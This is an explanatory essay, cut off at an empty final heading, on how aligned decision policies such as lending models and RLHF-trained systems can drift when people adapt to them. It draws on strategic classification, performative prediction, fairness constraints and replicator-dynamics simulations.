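# Whether an Aligned Policy Stays Aligned When People and Agents Adapt to It

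## What alignment on a fixed population means

An AI system is aligned when its behaviour agrees with people's goals, values and ethical principles. Developers usually pursue alignment by training and testing a system on data about one set of people, then using it on others like them. This method relies on those others remaining similar to the people in the data, even after the system starts making decisions about them.

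An applicant for a bank loan may have good reason to change her behavior in response to how the bank scores applications. Suppose the bank uses a model, and in its past records people who used little of their credit card limit repaid more often. The applicant hears of this, borrows from a relative to clear her card a week before she applies, and gets the loan. She owes as much as before and is as likely to default, and the model hasn't changed. But the link between card balances and repayment has weakened because the bank made loans depend on card balances. Another applicant might respond by actually paying off debts, and a third might decide not to apply.

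A *policy* is a rule or model, such as a lending model, that maps what it observes to decisions or answers. The *population* is the distribution of people or cases, with their features and outcomes, that the policy meets. A *response* is any change the policy causes in the affected people or agents, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Machine Learning and the Multiagent Alignment Problem*, a doctoral dissertation in computer science, Raab (2024) asked whether a system aligned by the current leading approaches stays aligned as intelligent agents adapt to each other. Raab's short answer is that it depends on the other agents' incentives, the dynamics of the environment, and how much the agents' actions affect one another. In some models the answer is clearly no. For example, in one of Raab's lending simulations, fairness constraints can widen the inequality between groups.

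### The form that the leading methods share

Engineers can rarely read or repair the inner workings of a trained model. Where better data and output filters do not solve a problem, they therefore change what the training process optimises. Raab writes the leading approaches in a single form:

minimise L(θ, D) over θ, subject to V(θ, D) ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and D for the population. L is the loss, which measures how bad the policy's errors are on average. V is the alignment constraint, a measure of unwanted behaviour that training must keep at or below the limit ε. For a lender, L might be the share of applicants that the policy misjudges, and V might measure how far approval rates differ between groups. Both depend on D, but developers don't have data on the whole population, so they estimate L and V from a finite sample of past cases.

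Group fairness rules are one source of V. *Demographic parity* requires the policy to accept every group at the same rate. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates (the share of qualified applicants accepted) and equal false positive rates (the share of unqualified applicants accepted) across groups. An applicant is qualified if they would meet the standard the policy screens for, such as repaying the loan. Raab measures the violation of either rule by the variance of the relevant rates across groups, which is zero when those rates are equal.

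For example, suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants, each with 50 qualified people, and accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups. Each group receives 40 + 5 = 45 loans, so the policy meets both rules exactly on this population, and neither rule refers to any other population.

Language models need a different source of V, because nobody can list all the ways in which an answer might be harmful. Developers instead collect examples of behaviour, have people label them, and train a second model to predict the labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to the objective itself. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call it the dominant paradigm for aligning language models to human preferences. It has three steps:

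1. Supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts.
2. Reward modelling. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which gives a score to answer y for prompt x. The usual fit assumes that people prefer the first of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of preference.
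3. Reinforcement learning. Developers adjust the language model to raise its average reward over a distribution of prompts, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) was an early demonstration and introduced the InstructGPT models. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

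Safe RLHF adds a constraint to the objective of ordinary RLHF. Developers fit a second model, the cost model c(x, y), to human judgments of harmfulness, then maximise reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold τ. This is Raab's form, with average cost as V and τ as ε. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes the Safe RLHF objective as the standard constrained objective for RLHF.

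Training assumes a fixed population in two ways, though less visibly than in lending. It draws prompts from one distribution, and it scores every answer with reward and cost models that don't change after developers fit them. If the cost averages 0.02 on ordinary prompts and 0.32 on risky ones, and one prompt in ten is risky, the overall average is 0.05, which just meets a threshold of 0.05. If users then discover that the assistant is good at risky requests, and the share of such prompts doubles to one in five, the average cost rises to 0.08, although the assistant answers each prompt exactly as before. There is no reason to expect a safety margin, because Chittepu and colleagues show that when the limit binds, the best trade-off between reward and cost puts the average cost exactly at the threshold. They also warn that their method may be sensitive to a mismatch between the prompts used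 for calibration and those that users send.

Raab calls the belief that D will stay fixed a "tacit assumption", and labels methods that rest on it "present normative" because they impose a standard tied to the present population. *Fixed-population alignment* is a plainer name for the same thing. The assumption is much older than alignment research. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that in the usual formulation of machine learning, a model's predictions cannot alter the source of the data.

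### How a policy changes its own population

Once a policy is in use, the policy and the population influence each other. The bank's first model changes who applies and what they show the bank. The bank trains its second model on the resulting records, and that model changes the applicants again. This cycle can be written as θ₁ → D₁ → θ₂ → D₂, and so on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write D(θ) for the population that appears after policy θ is deployed. Theorists have studied when this cycle of repeated retraining settles down.

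People can respond to a policy without trying to game it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a lender that charges higher interest to people with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Predictions can also be self-defeating. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation service recommends the fastest road, and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest.

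Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. In a recession, people lose their jobs and default whatever rule the bank applies. Raab distinguishes such outside causes (interest rates, growth, employment, migration) from the shifts that the policy itself produces. The test is whether the change would have happened under a different policy. For a recession, the bank can forecast one future population and compare all its candidate policies on it. When the policy causes the change, each candidate produces a different population, and past records cover only the policies the bank has already tried. In practice, the same records contain both kinds of change, so it is easy to mistake the policy's effects for outside changes.

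### What can move

Raab breaks a lender's population into parts that can shift separately: the features applicants show, the share of each group that is qualified, and the share of each group that participates. The effect on alignment depends on which part shifts. The table keeps the lending policy from the earlier example and changes one part at a time.

| What changes | Accepted, group A | Accepted, group B | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
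|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 45% | Met | Met |
| Group B's qualification rate falls from 50% to 30% | 45% | 31% | Violated | Met |
| Unqualified people in group A learn to look qualified, and 30% of them now get loans | 55% | 45% | Violated | Violated |
| Half of group B, typical of the rest, stops applying | 45% | 45% | Met | Met |

In the second row, equalized odds still holds because it compares qualified people with qualified people and unqualified with unqualified, and the model treats both kinds as it did before. Demographic parity doesn't separate the two, and its violation on Raab's measure rises from 0 to 0.0049, exceeding a limit of 0.001, which tolerates a gap of about 6 percentage points between two groups. The third row is the worst for the lender, which now breaks both rules and makes more bad loans.

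In the last row the constraint still holds, but group B has gone from half of all applicants to a third. If the bank retrains to minimise its average loss, mistakes about group B will count for less than they did. A constraint can therefore hold today while the population changes in a way that makes the next policy worse for one group. Population changes can also help. If group B's qualification rate later climbs back to 50%, the violation in the second row disappears without any action by the bank.

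People's preferences and their reports of them can also change, and for systems trained on human feedback these changes matter most. People who use a recommender or an assistant for months may come to want different things. They may also learn that a certain rating gets them better answers, and give that rating regardless of what they think of the answer. A change in preferences changes what the reward model should predict, while strategic rating changes only the evidence about those preferences. A developer who sees only the ratings cannot easily tell which has happened.

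Institutions and other algorithms adapt to a policy as well as individuals, and *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three. For example, employers revise their hiring procedures around a screening tool, and pricing algorithms that learn against one another can arrive at prices above the competitive level without communicating.

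### Older statements of the problem

Economists and social scientists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas applied it to the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in those models summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes the equations. Lucas concluded that such models could not validly compare policies, however well they had fitted past data. One example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers who see their own price rise cannot tell at once whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up, so surprise inflation raises output for a time. If the government keeps inflation high to sustain that gain, suppliers come to expect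 the inflation and the gain disappears. Lucas still thought people's responses could be forecast when policy follows a stable rule that the public understands.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made a related remark in 1975. Central banks had begun to steer by the money supply, and whichever measure of money they chose, its statistical relation to national income tended to break down. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) report that Goodhart's law originally held that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone starts to use it for control. They add that a law of the psychologist Donald Campbell arguably came first. Campbell held that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In one of his cases, a school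 programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Both laws concern people who manipulate a measure because something depends on it. The problem for aligned policies is wider, as Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, since the drivers on the congested road were not trying to manipulate anything.

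An older result is more hopeful. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the proof, if forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. But this result concerns only accuracy, which is a weaker property than it may seem. For example, a forecast that every depositor will withdraw their money tomorrow might well come true by causing a bank run. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows formally that a predictor can be calibrated on the population it produces, so that about 30% of the people it rates at 30% risk do default, and still have the highest loss of all the predictors compared.

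### When the objective is right and alignment still fails

Much alignment research deals with objectives that misstate or omit what people want. Solving that problem would not answer Raab's question. Even if developers could represent present goals precisely and a model could learn them, other agents with their own incentives could move the system away from the conditions of its training. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that a system may match its specification perfectly, including the values in it, and still make things worse when the agents around it adapt. The lender in the second row of the table may want only equal acceptance rates. Its constraint requires exactly that, and the policy met it on the day of the test.

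One could reply that this is a faulty objective after all, and that the bank should have minimised L(θ, D(θ)), the loss on the population that its policy would create. Formally that is correct. Following Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the loss after deployment splits into two parts:

L(θ, D(θ)) = L(θ, D) + [L(θ, D(θ)) − L(θ, D)]

The first term is the loss on the present population, which ordinary training measures. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the population's response to the policy. V splits in the same way, so a policy can satisfy its constraint on D and break it on D(θ). To calculate the bracketed term, the bank would have to know what applicants will do under a lending rule it has not yet tried. It cannot learn this by thinking harder about what it values or by collecting more of today's applications.

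## When people change what the policy sees

To predict how applicants will react to a new lending rule, a bank can start by assuming that people change what they show the bank when a loan is worth more to them than the money and effort the change takes. Computer scientists call the theory built on this assumption *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses school admissions as a motivating example. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might want to favor applicants with more books at home. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

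### Who crosses the threshold

The theory describes a game in which the institution moves first.

1. The institution announces a policy f, which accepts or rejects people according to their features x.
2. Each person compares the gain from acceptance with the cost c(x, x′) of changing their features from x to x′.
3. Anyone who can get accepted at a worthwhile cost makes the cheapest change that achieves it. Everyone else stays put.
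4. The institution applies f to the features that people now show.

In symbols, a person who starts with features x ends up showing their *best response*:

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so a rejected person moves if they can gain acceptance at a cost of at most 1. (Hardt and colleagues score rejection as −1, so their cut-off is 2.) If the bank knows the cost function, it can work out the population D(θ) that a rule will produce before trying the rule on anyone.

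A lender has 100 loan applicants, twenty at each of the credit scores 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85. The numbers who would repay at each score are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 18, respectively. If the lender expects applicants not to respond to its threshold, it sets the threshold at 60, because most applicants above that score would repay and most below it wouldn't. It makes 74 correct decisions, approving 46 applicants who would repay and refusing 28 who wouldn't.

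Now suppose that raising a score costs 0.1 per point, and people will raise theirs by up to 10 points to get a loan. The applicants at 55 need 5 more points to reach the threshold, so they raise their scores at a cost of 0.5 each. Those at 45 don't, because it would cost them 1.5. The lender now accepts 80 people instead of 60. If the applicants who raised their scores are no more likely to repay than before, 26 of the 80 loans go bad, and the number of correct decisions falls to 70.

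A lender that anticipates this can raise the threshold to 66. The applicants at 55 would then need 11 more points, so they give up, while those at 65 pay 0.1 for the one point they lack. The lender accepts the same 60 people as in its original plan and again gets 74 decisions right.

The lender can find this threshold by hand when there is one score and one known cost. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes close to the best possible accuracy when the cost function is *separable*, meaning it has the form c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. They also prove that for general cost functions, even a good approximation is computationally intractable under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they had the spammers' costs partly wrong and the spammers gamed the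 classifier only a little.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, for any two sets of features, moving from one to the other must be free in at least one direction. For example, if one applicant has a steady job and large debts, and another has no debts but has just been hired, neither could take on the other's profile for free.

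### Gaming and improvement

So far the climbers have raised their scores without becoming more able to repay. But some of them might raise their scores by paying off debts, which would make them safer borrowers. Suppose all twenty applicants at 55 do this, and 12 of them repay instead of 8. The lender sees the same scores as before but makes 74 correct decisions instead of 70.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this difference into a definition. Let Y be the quality that the institution cares about, such as repayment. The improvement that a policy f brings about is

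I(f) = (average Y after people respond to f) − (average Y before)

If I(f) is positive, the policy encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. The paper's example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may be more likely to contribute. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributing and skill in either case, but applicants who rush to contribute will become more skilled only in the first.

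Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Designing good incentives is at least as hard as discovering causes, because any procedure that reliably finds policies with positive I(f) could also be used to work out which variables cause which.

Miller and colleagues show that dropping every feature that is only a symptom of the desired quality is an unreliable rule, because a policy's effect also depends on people's costs. In one example, a feature X raises the quality Y, Y raises a second feature Z, and the policy uses only Z. People could raise Z directly without changing Y, but if changing X and Z together has a lower cost than changing Z alone, they will change both. With a cost of ½(1.25a² − 1.5ab + 1.25b²) for raising X by a and Z by b, people raise X by 0.75 and Z by 1.25, and Y rises by 0.75. If the middle term is positive instead, the same policy lowers Y by 0.75.

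*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when an evaluator can get people to make the right kind of effort. A teacher sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it more than studying does. If test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies.

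Whether a grading rule can get the student to study depends on how much dishonest effort it takes to replace an hour of studying. Here the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, a total of 80 minutes to save an hour. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, the replacement would take 40 minutes in total, and a rational student would never study under any grading rule that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that whenever some such rule can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

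A policy can therefore sometimes improve the population it meets, which is good for alignment. But the teacher must know how each kind of effort affects each mark, and Miller and colleagues show that this kind of causal knowledge is indispensable. The student must also understand the grading rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies people who may misunderstand the rule, the causal links between features, or both.

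### The price of a stricter threshold

Institutions that cannot tell gaming from improvement usually become stricter, as the lender did when it raised its threshold to 66. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines how this affects people who were qualified all along. It defines the *social burden* of a policy as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they choose to incur it. In the lending example, 58 of the 100 applicants are qualified.

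| Threshold | Do people respond? | Accepted | Good loans | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 60 | 46 | 74 | 0.17 |
| 60 | Yes | 80 | 54 | 70 | 0.17 |
| 66 | Yes | 60 | 46 | 74 | 0.32 |

The stricter threshold restores the lender's accuracy but nearly doubles the burden. The twelve good borrowers at 65 must now buy a point that has nothing to do with whether they will repay, and any who refuse on principle get no loan. Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever it costs people more to look like a better prospect and nothing to look like a worse one. Under those conditions, any policy that is more accurate than the naive threshold after people respond also imposes a higher burden.

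The result depends on how one measures effort. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the effort that qualified people actually make. In the example, that figure falls from 0.07 to 0.02 per qualified person when the threshold rises, because the eight good borrowers at 55 have given up. The lower figure does not mean they are better off.

Strictness also affects groups differently. Suppose the lender serves a second group of 100 people, group B, with the same scores and repayment rates as the first group, A. Raising a score costs people in group B three times as much, perhaps because they have no relative to borrow from. At a threshold of 60, the policy accepts 60% of each group on the day of the test and satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. When people respond, the applicants at 55 in group A cross the threshold, but those in group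 B stay where they are because the move would cost them 1.5. The policy now accepts 80% of group A and 60% of group B. On Raab's measure, the violation of demographic parity is 0.01, ten times the limit of 0.001 used earlier. The policy also violates equalized odds, accepting 93% of the creditworthy people in group A and 79% in group B.

Raising the threshold to 66 fixes all of this by the policy's own measures. People at 65 in both groups can gain the one point they need, the policy accepts 60% of each group, and both fairness rules hold again. But the burden on creditworthy applicants rises from 0.52 to 0.95 in group B and from 0.17 to 0.32 in group A. A constraint on acceptance rates does not measure this difference, so the policy can still count as aligned while it becomes much harder on one group. Milli and colleagues prove that when two groups differ only in how hard it is for their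 members to raise their scores, the gap in burden cannot shrink as the threshold rises.

Group B would be no better off even if group A's climbers had truly improved. The lender would make fewer bad loans, but it would still accept 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Rewarding real improvement protects the lender's accuracy, but it protects a fairness constraint only if both groups are able to improve.

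Groups can also differ in what they expect to gain. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a contest for a fixed number of places in which groups have the same spread of ability and face the same neutral selection rule. One group expects less from winning, for instance because its members have seen people like them earn lower pay in the same jobs, so they rationally put in less effort and win fewer places.

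Milli and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 real American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The researchers assumed a fixed cost per point and found that the gap in burden between the two groups widened steadily as the threshold rose. They did not observe how any borrower responded to a change in the threshold.

Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold between the naive one and the strictest useful one, depending on who bears the burden. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid are badly placed to put effort into proving it, which is a reason for leniency. But aid organisations have limited supplies, and every false claim uses some of them up.

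### A field experiment in Kenya

Most of this literature is theoretical. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested the theory on 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. The researchers built an app that imitates those of Kenya's digital lenders, which compute credit scores from records of how people use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid small cash rewards.

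In the first of the experiment's two main stages, the researchers paid people for single behaviours chosen at random, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent that week, to learn how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than those at the 10th. This is some evidence from real behaviour that some people can adapt more easily than others, which is the assumption behind the worry about fairness.

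In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week if the app guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw the scoring rule, and whether that rule was a standard one or a robust one designed to withstand manipulation. To build the robust rule, they assumed that people shift each behaviour in proportion to its weight in the rule, divided by how hard that behaviour is to change. They then chose the weights that would predict best after that shift. The standard rule for income put a large weight on outgoing texts. The robust rule cut that weight by almost three quarters but left the weight on outgoing calls nearly unchanged.

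*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the study by Björkegren and colleagues, reports that revealing the rule reduced performance by 23% for standard rules and 9.3% for robust rules. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. An earlier version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), put the losses at 17% and 6%. In both versions, robust rules lost much less performance than standard ones.

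The experiment directly supports the idea that a policy can stay aligned by relying on features that are expensive to change. In the lending example, nobody would move if a point cost more than 0.2, and the policy would behave exactly as it did in testing. However, the features that are hardest to fake may not be the ones that predict best. Somebody also has to measure the costs, which took months of randomised payments in Kenya.

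There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the numbers. The rules were poor predictors to begin with, with a three-feature rule explaining about 2% of the variation in income. The stakes were a few dollars a week, and participants had only a week to adapt to each challenge. But the researchers had shown everyone during enrolment how to change various behaviours, which ordinary borrowers would have to find out for themselves.

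Björkegren and colleagues also cite cases with higher stakes. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

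### When people respond less than the theory expects

A common objection to strategic classification is that few people behave like the applicants in these models. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) notes that people do adapt but seldom have full information about the rule. Even with full information, they may be unable to use it. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) argues that a person facing a complicated model cannot consider every possible change and will at most pick the best of a few options. A university applicant, for instance, might decide only whether to retake a language test.

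The Kenyan data support this. When participants knew that the app rewarded high earners but could not see the rule, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule moved, on average, in the direction it rewarded. Both estimates were too noisy to distinguish statistically from no change. The researchers also asked 177 people, including academics and survey staff, to predict how participants would respond to payments for particular behaviours. These forecasters ranked the behaviours fairly well but overestimated how easily participants would manipulate them.

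This objection matters, partly because defending against a response that never comes also does harm. If the lender raises its threshold to 66 and nobody reacts, it turns away all twenty applicants at 65, twelve of whom would have repaid. It makes 70 correct decisions, the same number as if it had kept the threshold at 60 and everyone had reacted, so overestimating how much people will react can lead to as many wrong decisions as underestimating it.

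But a weak response today may grow. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to share what they had learned about Amazon's recommendation algorithms. Milli and colleagues, who mention this case, suggest that an institution could start from the naive threshold and raise it gradually as people learn. Some people will also copy what worked for someone they know, without calculating anything. And some of the theoretical results, such as Miller and colleagues' theorem, hold even for people who only roughly maximise their gain.

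If people respond less when they don't know the rule, an institution might try to keep it secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. Secrecy would therefore protect demographic parity only if it held equally well for everyone. Suppose half of the applicants at 55 in group A learn how the lending rule works and nobody in group B does. The policy then accepts 70% of group A and 60% of group B, which breaks demographic parity even if the two groups have identical costs.

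An institution can also disclose one rule and use another. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, analyse a bank that publishes a simplified scoring model but uses a different one to make decisions. Applicants adapt to the published model, and the bank can choose that model for its effect on them. This lets the bank achieve a lower loss than it could with any single honest model. Applicants, meanwhile, may change their finances to meet criteria that do not decide their case. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also find that a bank's fear of losing customers or its reputation does not limit its deception enough to protect applicants.

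## When people copy whatever has paid off

Someone who doesn't know how a lender scores applications can still see how friends and neighbours have fared. A friend who built up a credit history, got a loan and now runs a small business gives them a reason to do the same. But if several neighbours got loans they couldn't repay and now live well, becoming creditworthy looks like wasted effort. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) builds a model of lending around this kind of imitation, and Raab's later claim that fairness constraints can widen inequality between groups depends on it.

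### The lending model

The model has two groups of equal size, A and B. Everyone is either qualified or unqualified, but the lender sees only a score. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people. These curves are the same in A and B. The groups differ only in their starting qualification rates, so any lasting gap must come from how the lender and applicants respond to each other rather than from an assumed difference in ability.

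Each round goes as follows.

1. The lender sets the score thresholds that earn it the most on the present population, subject to a fairness rule if there is one.
2. Applicants receive their decisions and the payoffs that come with them.
3. People compare notes within their own group, and some switch to being qualified or unqualified, depending on which has paid better.

For the third step, Raab uses the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory. If s is a group's qualification rate, its rate in the next round is

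s′ = sQ / (sQ + (1 − s)N)

where Q is the average payoff of the group's qualified members and N is the average payoff of its unqualified members. If Q equals N, nothing changes. If Q is twice N, a group that is half qualified becomes two-thirds qualified. The equation holds when people copy a way of life in proportion to how common it is around them and how well it pays. Nobody needs to know the lender's rule.

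Raab's simulations use these payoffs:

| | Lender refuses | Lender approves |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to an unqualified applicant | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Payoff to a qualified applicant | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Payoff to the lender, unqualified applicant | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Payoff to the lender, qualified applicant | −0.25 | 1.0 |

Approving a qualified applicant instead of refusing them gains the lender 1.25, and approving an unqualified one costs it 1. A lender under no constraint therefore approves anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 1/2.25, or 44%. In a group with qualification rate s, people reach that chance at the score

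θ = ½ ln(0.8(1 − s)/s)

The threshold is higher where s is lower, because a middling score is weaker evidence of qualification in a group with few qualified members.

### One round, three rules

Suppose that half of group A and 30% of group B are qualified at the start. With no constraint, the lender sets B's threshold at 0.31. This approves 75% of B's qualified members and 9.5% of its unqualified members, so

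Q = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.88

N = 0.905 × 0.1 + 0.095 × 5.5 = 0.61

Qualified members of group B do better than unqualified ones, so the group's qualification rate rises to 0.3 × 0.88 / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.61) = 0.38. Group A has a lower threshold, −0.11, which lets through 19% of its unqualified members. In A, N is 1.11 and Q is 0.93, so its qualification rate falls to 0.46 and the gap between the groups narrows.

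Under equalized odds, the lender must use the same threshold for both groups because their score curves are the same. It chooses 0.09, the best threshold for a population that is 40% qualified overall. Under demographic parity, it must approve the same share of each group. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, a 2020 paper by Zhang, Tu and colleagues, gives the condition for the best pair of thresholds. In this example, applicants right at the two thresholds must have chances of being qualified that average 44%. The lender meets this condition by raising A's threshold to 0.35, where the chance is 67%, and lowering B's to −0.21, where it is 22%.

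| Rule | Approved, A | Approved, B | Q and N, A | Q and N, B | Next rates, A and B | Long-run rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53% | 29% | 0.93, 1.11 | 0.88, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| Equalized odds | 48% | 34% | 0.91, 0.84 | 0.91, 0.84 | 0.52, 0.32 | 0.53, 0.33 |
| Demographic parity | 42% | 42% | 0.87, 0.58 | 0.94, 1.25 | 0.60, 0.24 | 0.88, 0 |

Demographic parity widens the gap from 20 points to 36 in a single round. The lower threshold in B raises qualified people's average payoff only from 0.88 to 0.94, because most of them would have got a loan anyway. But the share of unqualified people who get loans rises from 9.5% to 21%, and each of those loans is worth 5.5, which lifts their average payoff from 0.61 to 1.25. Members of B now see the unqualified doing better and copy them. In A the stricter threshold has the opposite effect.

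### Where the groups end up

With no constraint, each group settles where Q equals N. The equation is the same for both groups, so both settle at 43%. The gap narrows quickly, from 20 points at the start to 8 after one round and 3 after two.

Equalized odds freezes the gap. The replicator equation can be rewritten in terms of odds:

s′/(1 − s′) = [s/(1 − s)] × Q/N

When both groups face the same threshold, they have the same Q and N, so their odds of being qualified grow or shrink by the same factor. The odds in A start at 7/3 times those in B and stay at that ratio. The population average settles at 43%, the same as before, with A at 53% and B at 33%.

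Under demographic parity, the gap in qualification rates keeps widening. As B's rate falls, the lender has to lower B's threshold further to keep approvals equal, which makes being unqualified pay even better in B. After two rounds, the rates are 0.72 in A and 0.15 in B. In the end, 88% of A and nobody in B is qualified, and the lender approves 75% of each group. The lender's average payoff per applicant has fallen from 0.50 to 0.24. The average qualification rate across the two groups is 44%, almost the same as with no constraint, so the rule mainly shifts qualification from one group to the other.

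The lender in this example meets its constraint exactly in every round because it refits its thresholds each time the population changes. If it were slow to refit, approval rates would also diverge. An auditor who checked only approval rates would find no violations. This example is the strongest support in Raab's dissertation for the view that fixed-population alignment can do harm even when the policy meets its constraint.

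### How much depends on the payoffs

In Raab's payoffs, an unqualified person who gets a loan does more than five times as well as a qualified person who gets one. That might be realistic for a loan with no collateral and no way to collect the debt, but not for a mortgage, where a borrower who defaults loses the house.

If the payoff for an unqualified borrower is 0.9 instead of 5.5, being qualified pays better at every possible threshold, and both groups head towards full qualification under all three rules. Demographic parity still delays group B, with 60% qualified after one round compared with 68% under no constraint, but it no longer does the permanent harm it did when the payoff was 5.5.

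Other payoffs reverse the result for equalized odds. Suppose that a loan is worth 0.5 to anyone who gets it, and that becoming qualified costs 0.3. An unqualified person then gets 0.5 if refused and 1.0 if approved, while a qualified person gets 0.2 if refused and 0.7 if approved. Becoming qualified is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a loan by more than 60 percentage points. The increase is smaller than that when the threshold is so high that hardly anyone gets a loan, or so low that almost everyone does.

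With no constraint, a group that starts with more than 19% of its members qualified now rises to 73%, and one that starts below 19% falls to zero. In this example, group A is at 73% and group B is at 15%.

| Rule | Threshold for B | Qualified members of B approved | Unqualified members of B approved | Gain from qualifying in B (cost 0.30) | Long-run rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.76 | 60% | 4% | 0.28 | 0.73, 0 |
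| Equalized odds | 0.01 | 84% | 16% | 0.34 | 0.94, 0.51 |
| Demographic parity | −0.92 | 97% | 47% | 0.25 | 0.96, 0 |

An unconstrained lender now produces the worst outcome for B, and equalized odds prevents it. The common threshold is low enough to give B's members a real chance of getting a loan, but high enough that they need to be qualified to get one. Demographic parity lowers the threshold for B too far, from a standard that few can meet to one that about half of unqualified people can meet. Neither standard gives B's members enough reason to become qualified.

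Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury described this trap in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, workers decide whether to invest in becoming qualified, and employers judge them by a noisy test. Employers who expect few qualified workers in a group set a high standard for it. Investment then seldom pays off for that group, so few of its members invest, and the employers' belief proves true. A rule that requires equal rates of placement can break the pattern. But it can also lead to what Raab and Liu, following Coate and Loury, call a "patronizing equilibrium", in which employers lower the standard for the disadvantaged group to fill their quota. Members of that group then have less reason to invest, so employers continue to believe, correctly, that they are less qualified.

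The large payoff explains why leaving the lender unconstrained works so well in Raab's simulations, and also part of the harm from demographic parity. But demographic parity would still be a concern without that payoff. The case against equalized odds is weaker, because it depends on the two groups converging when the lender is unconstrained.

### Who copies whom

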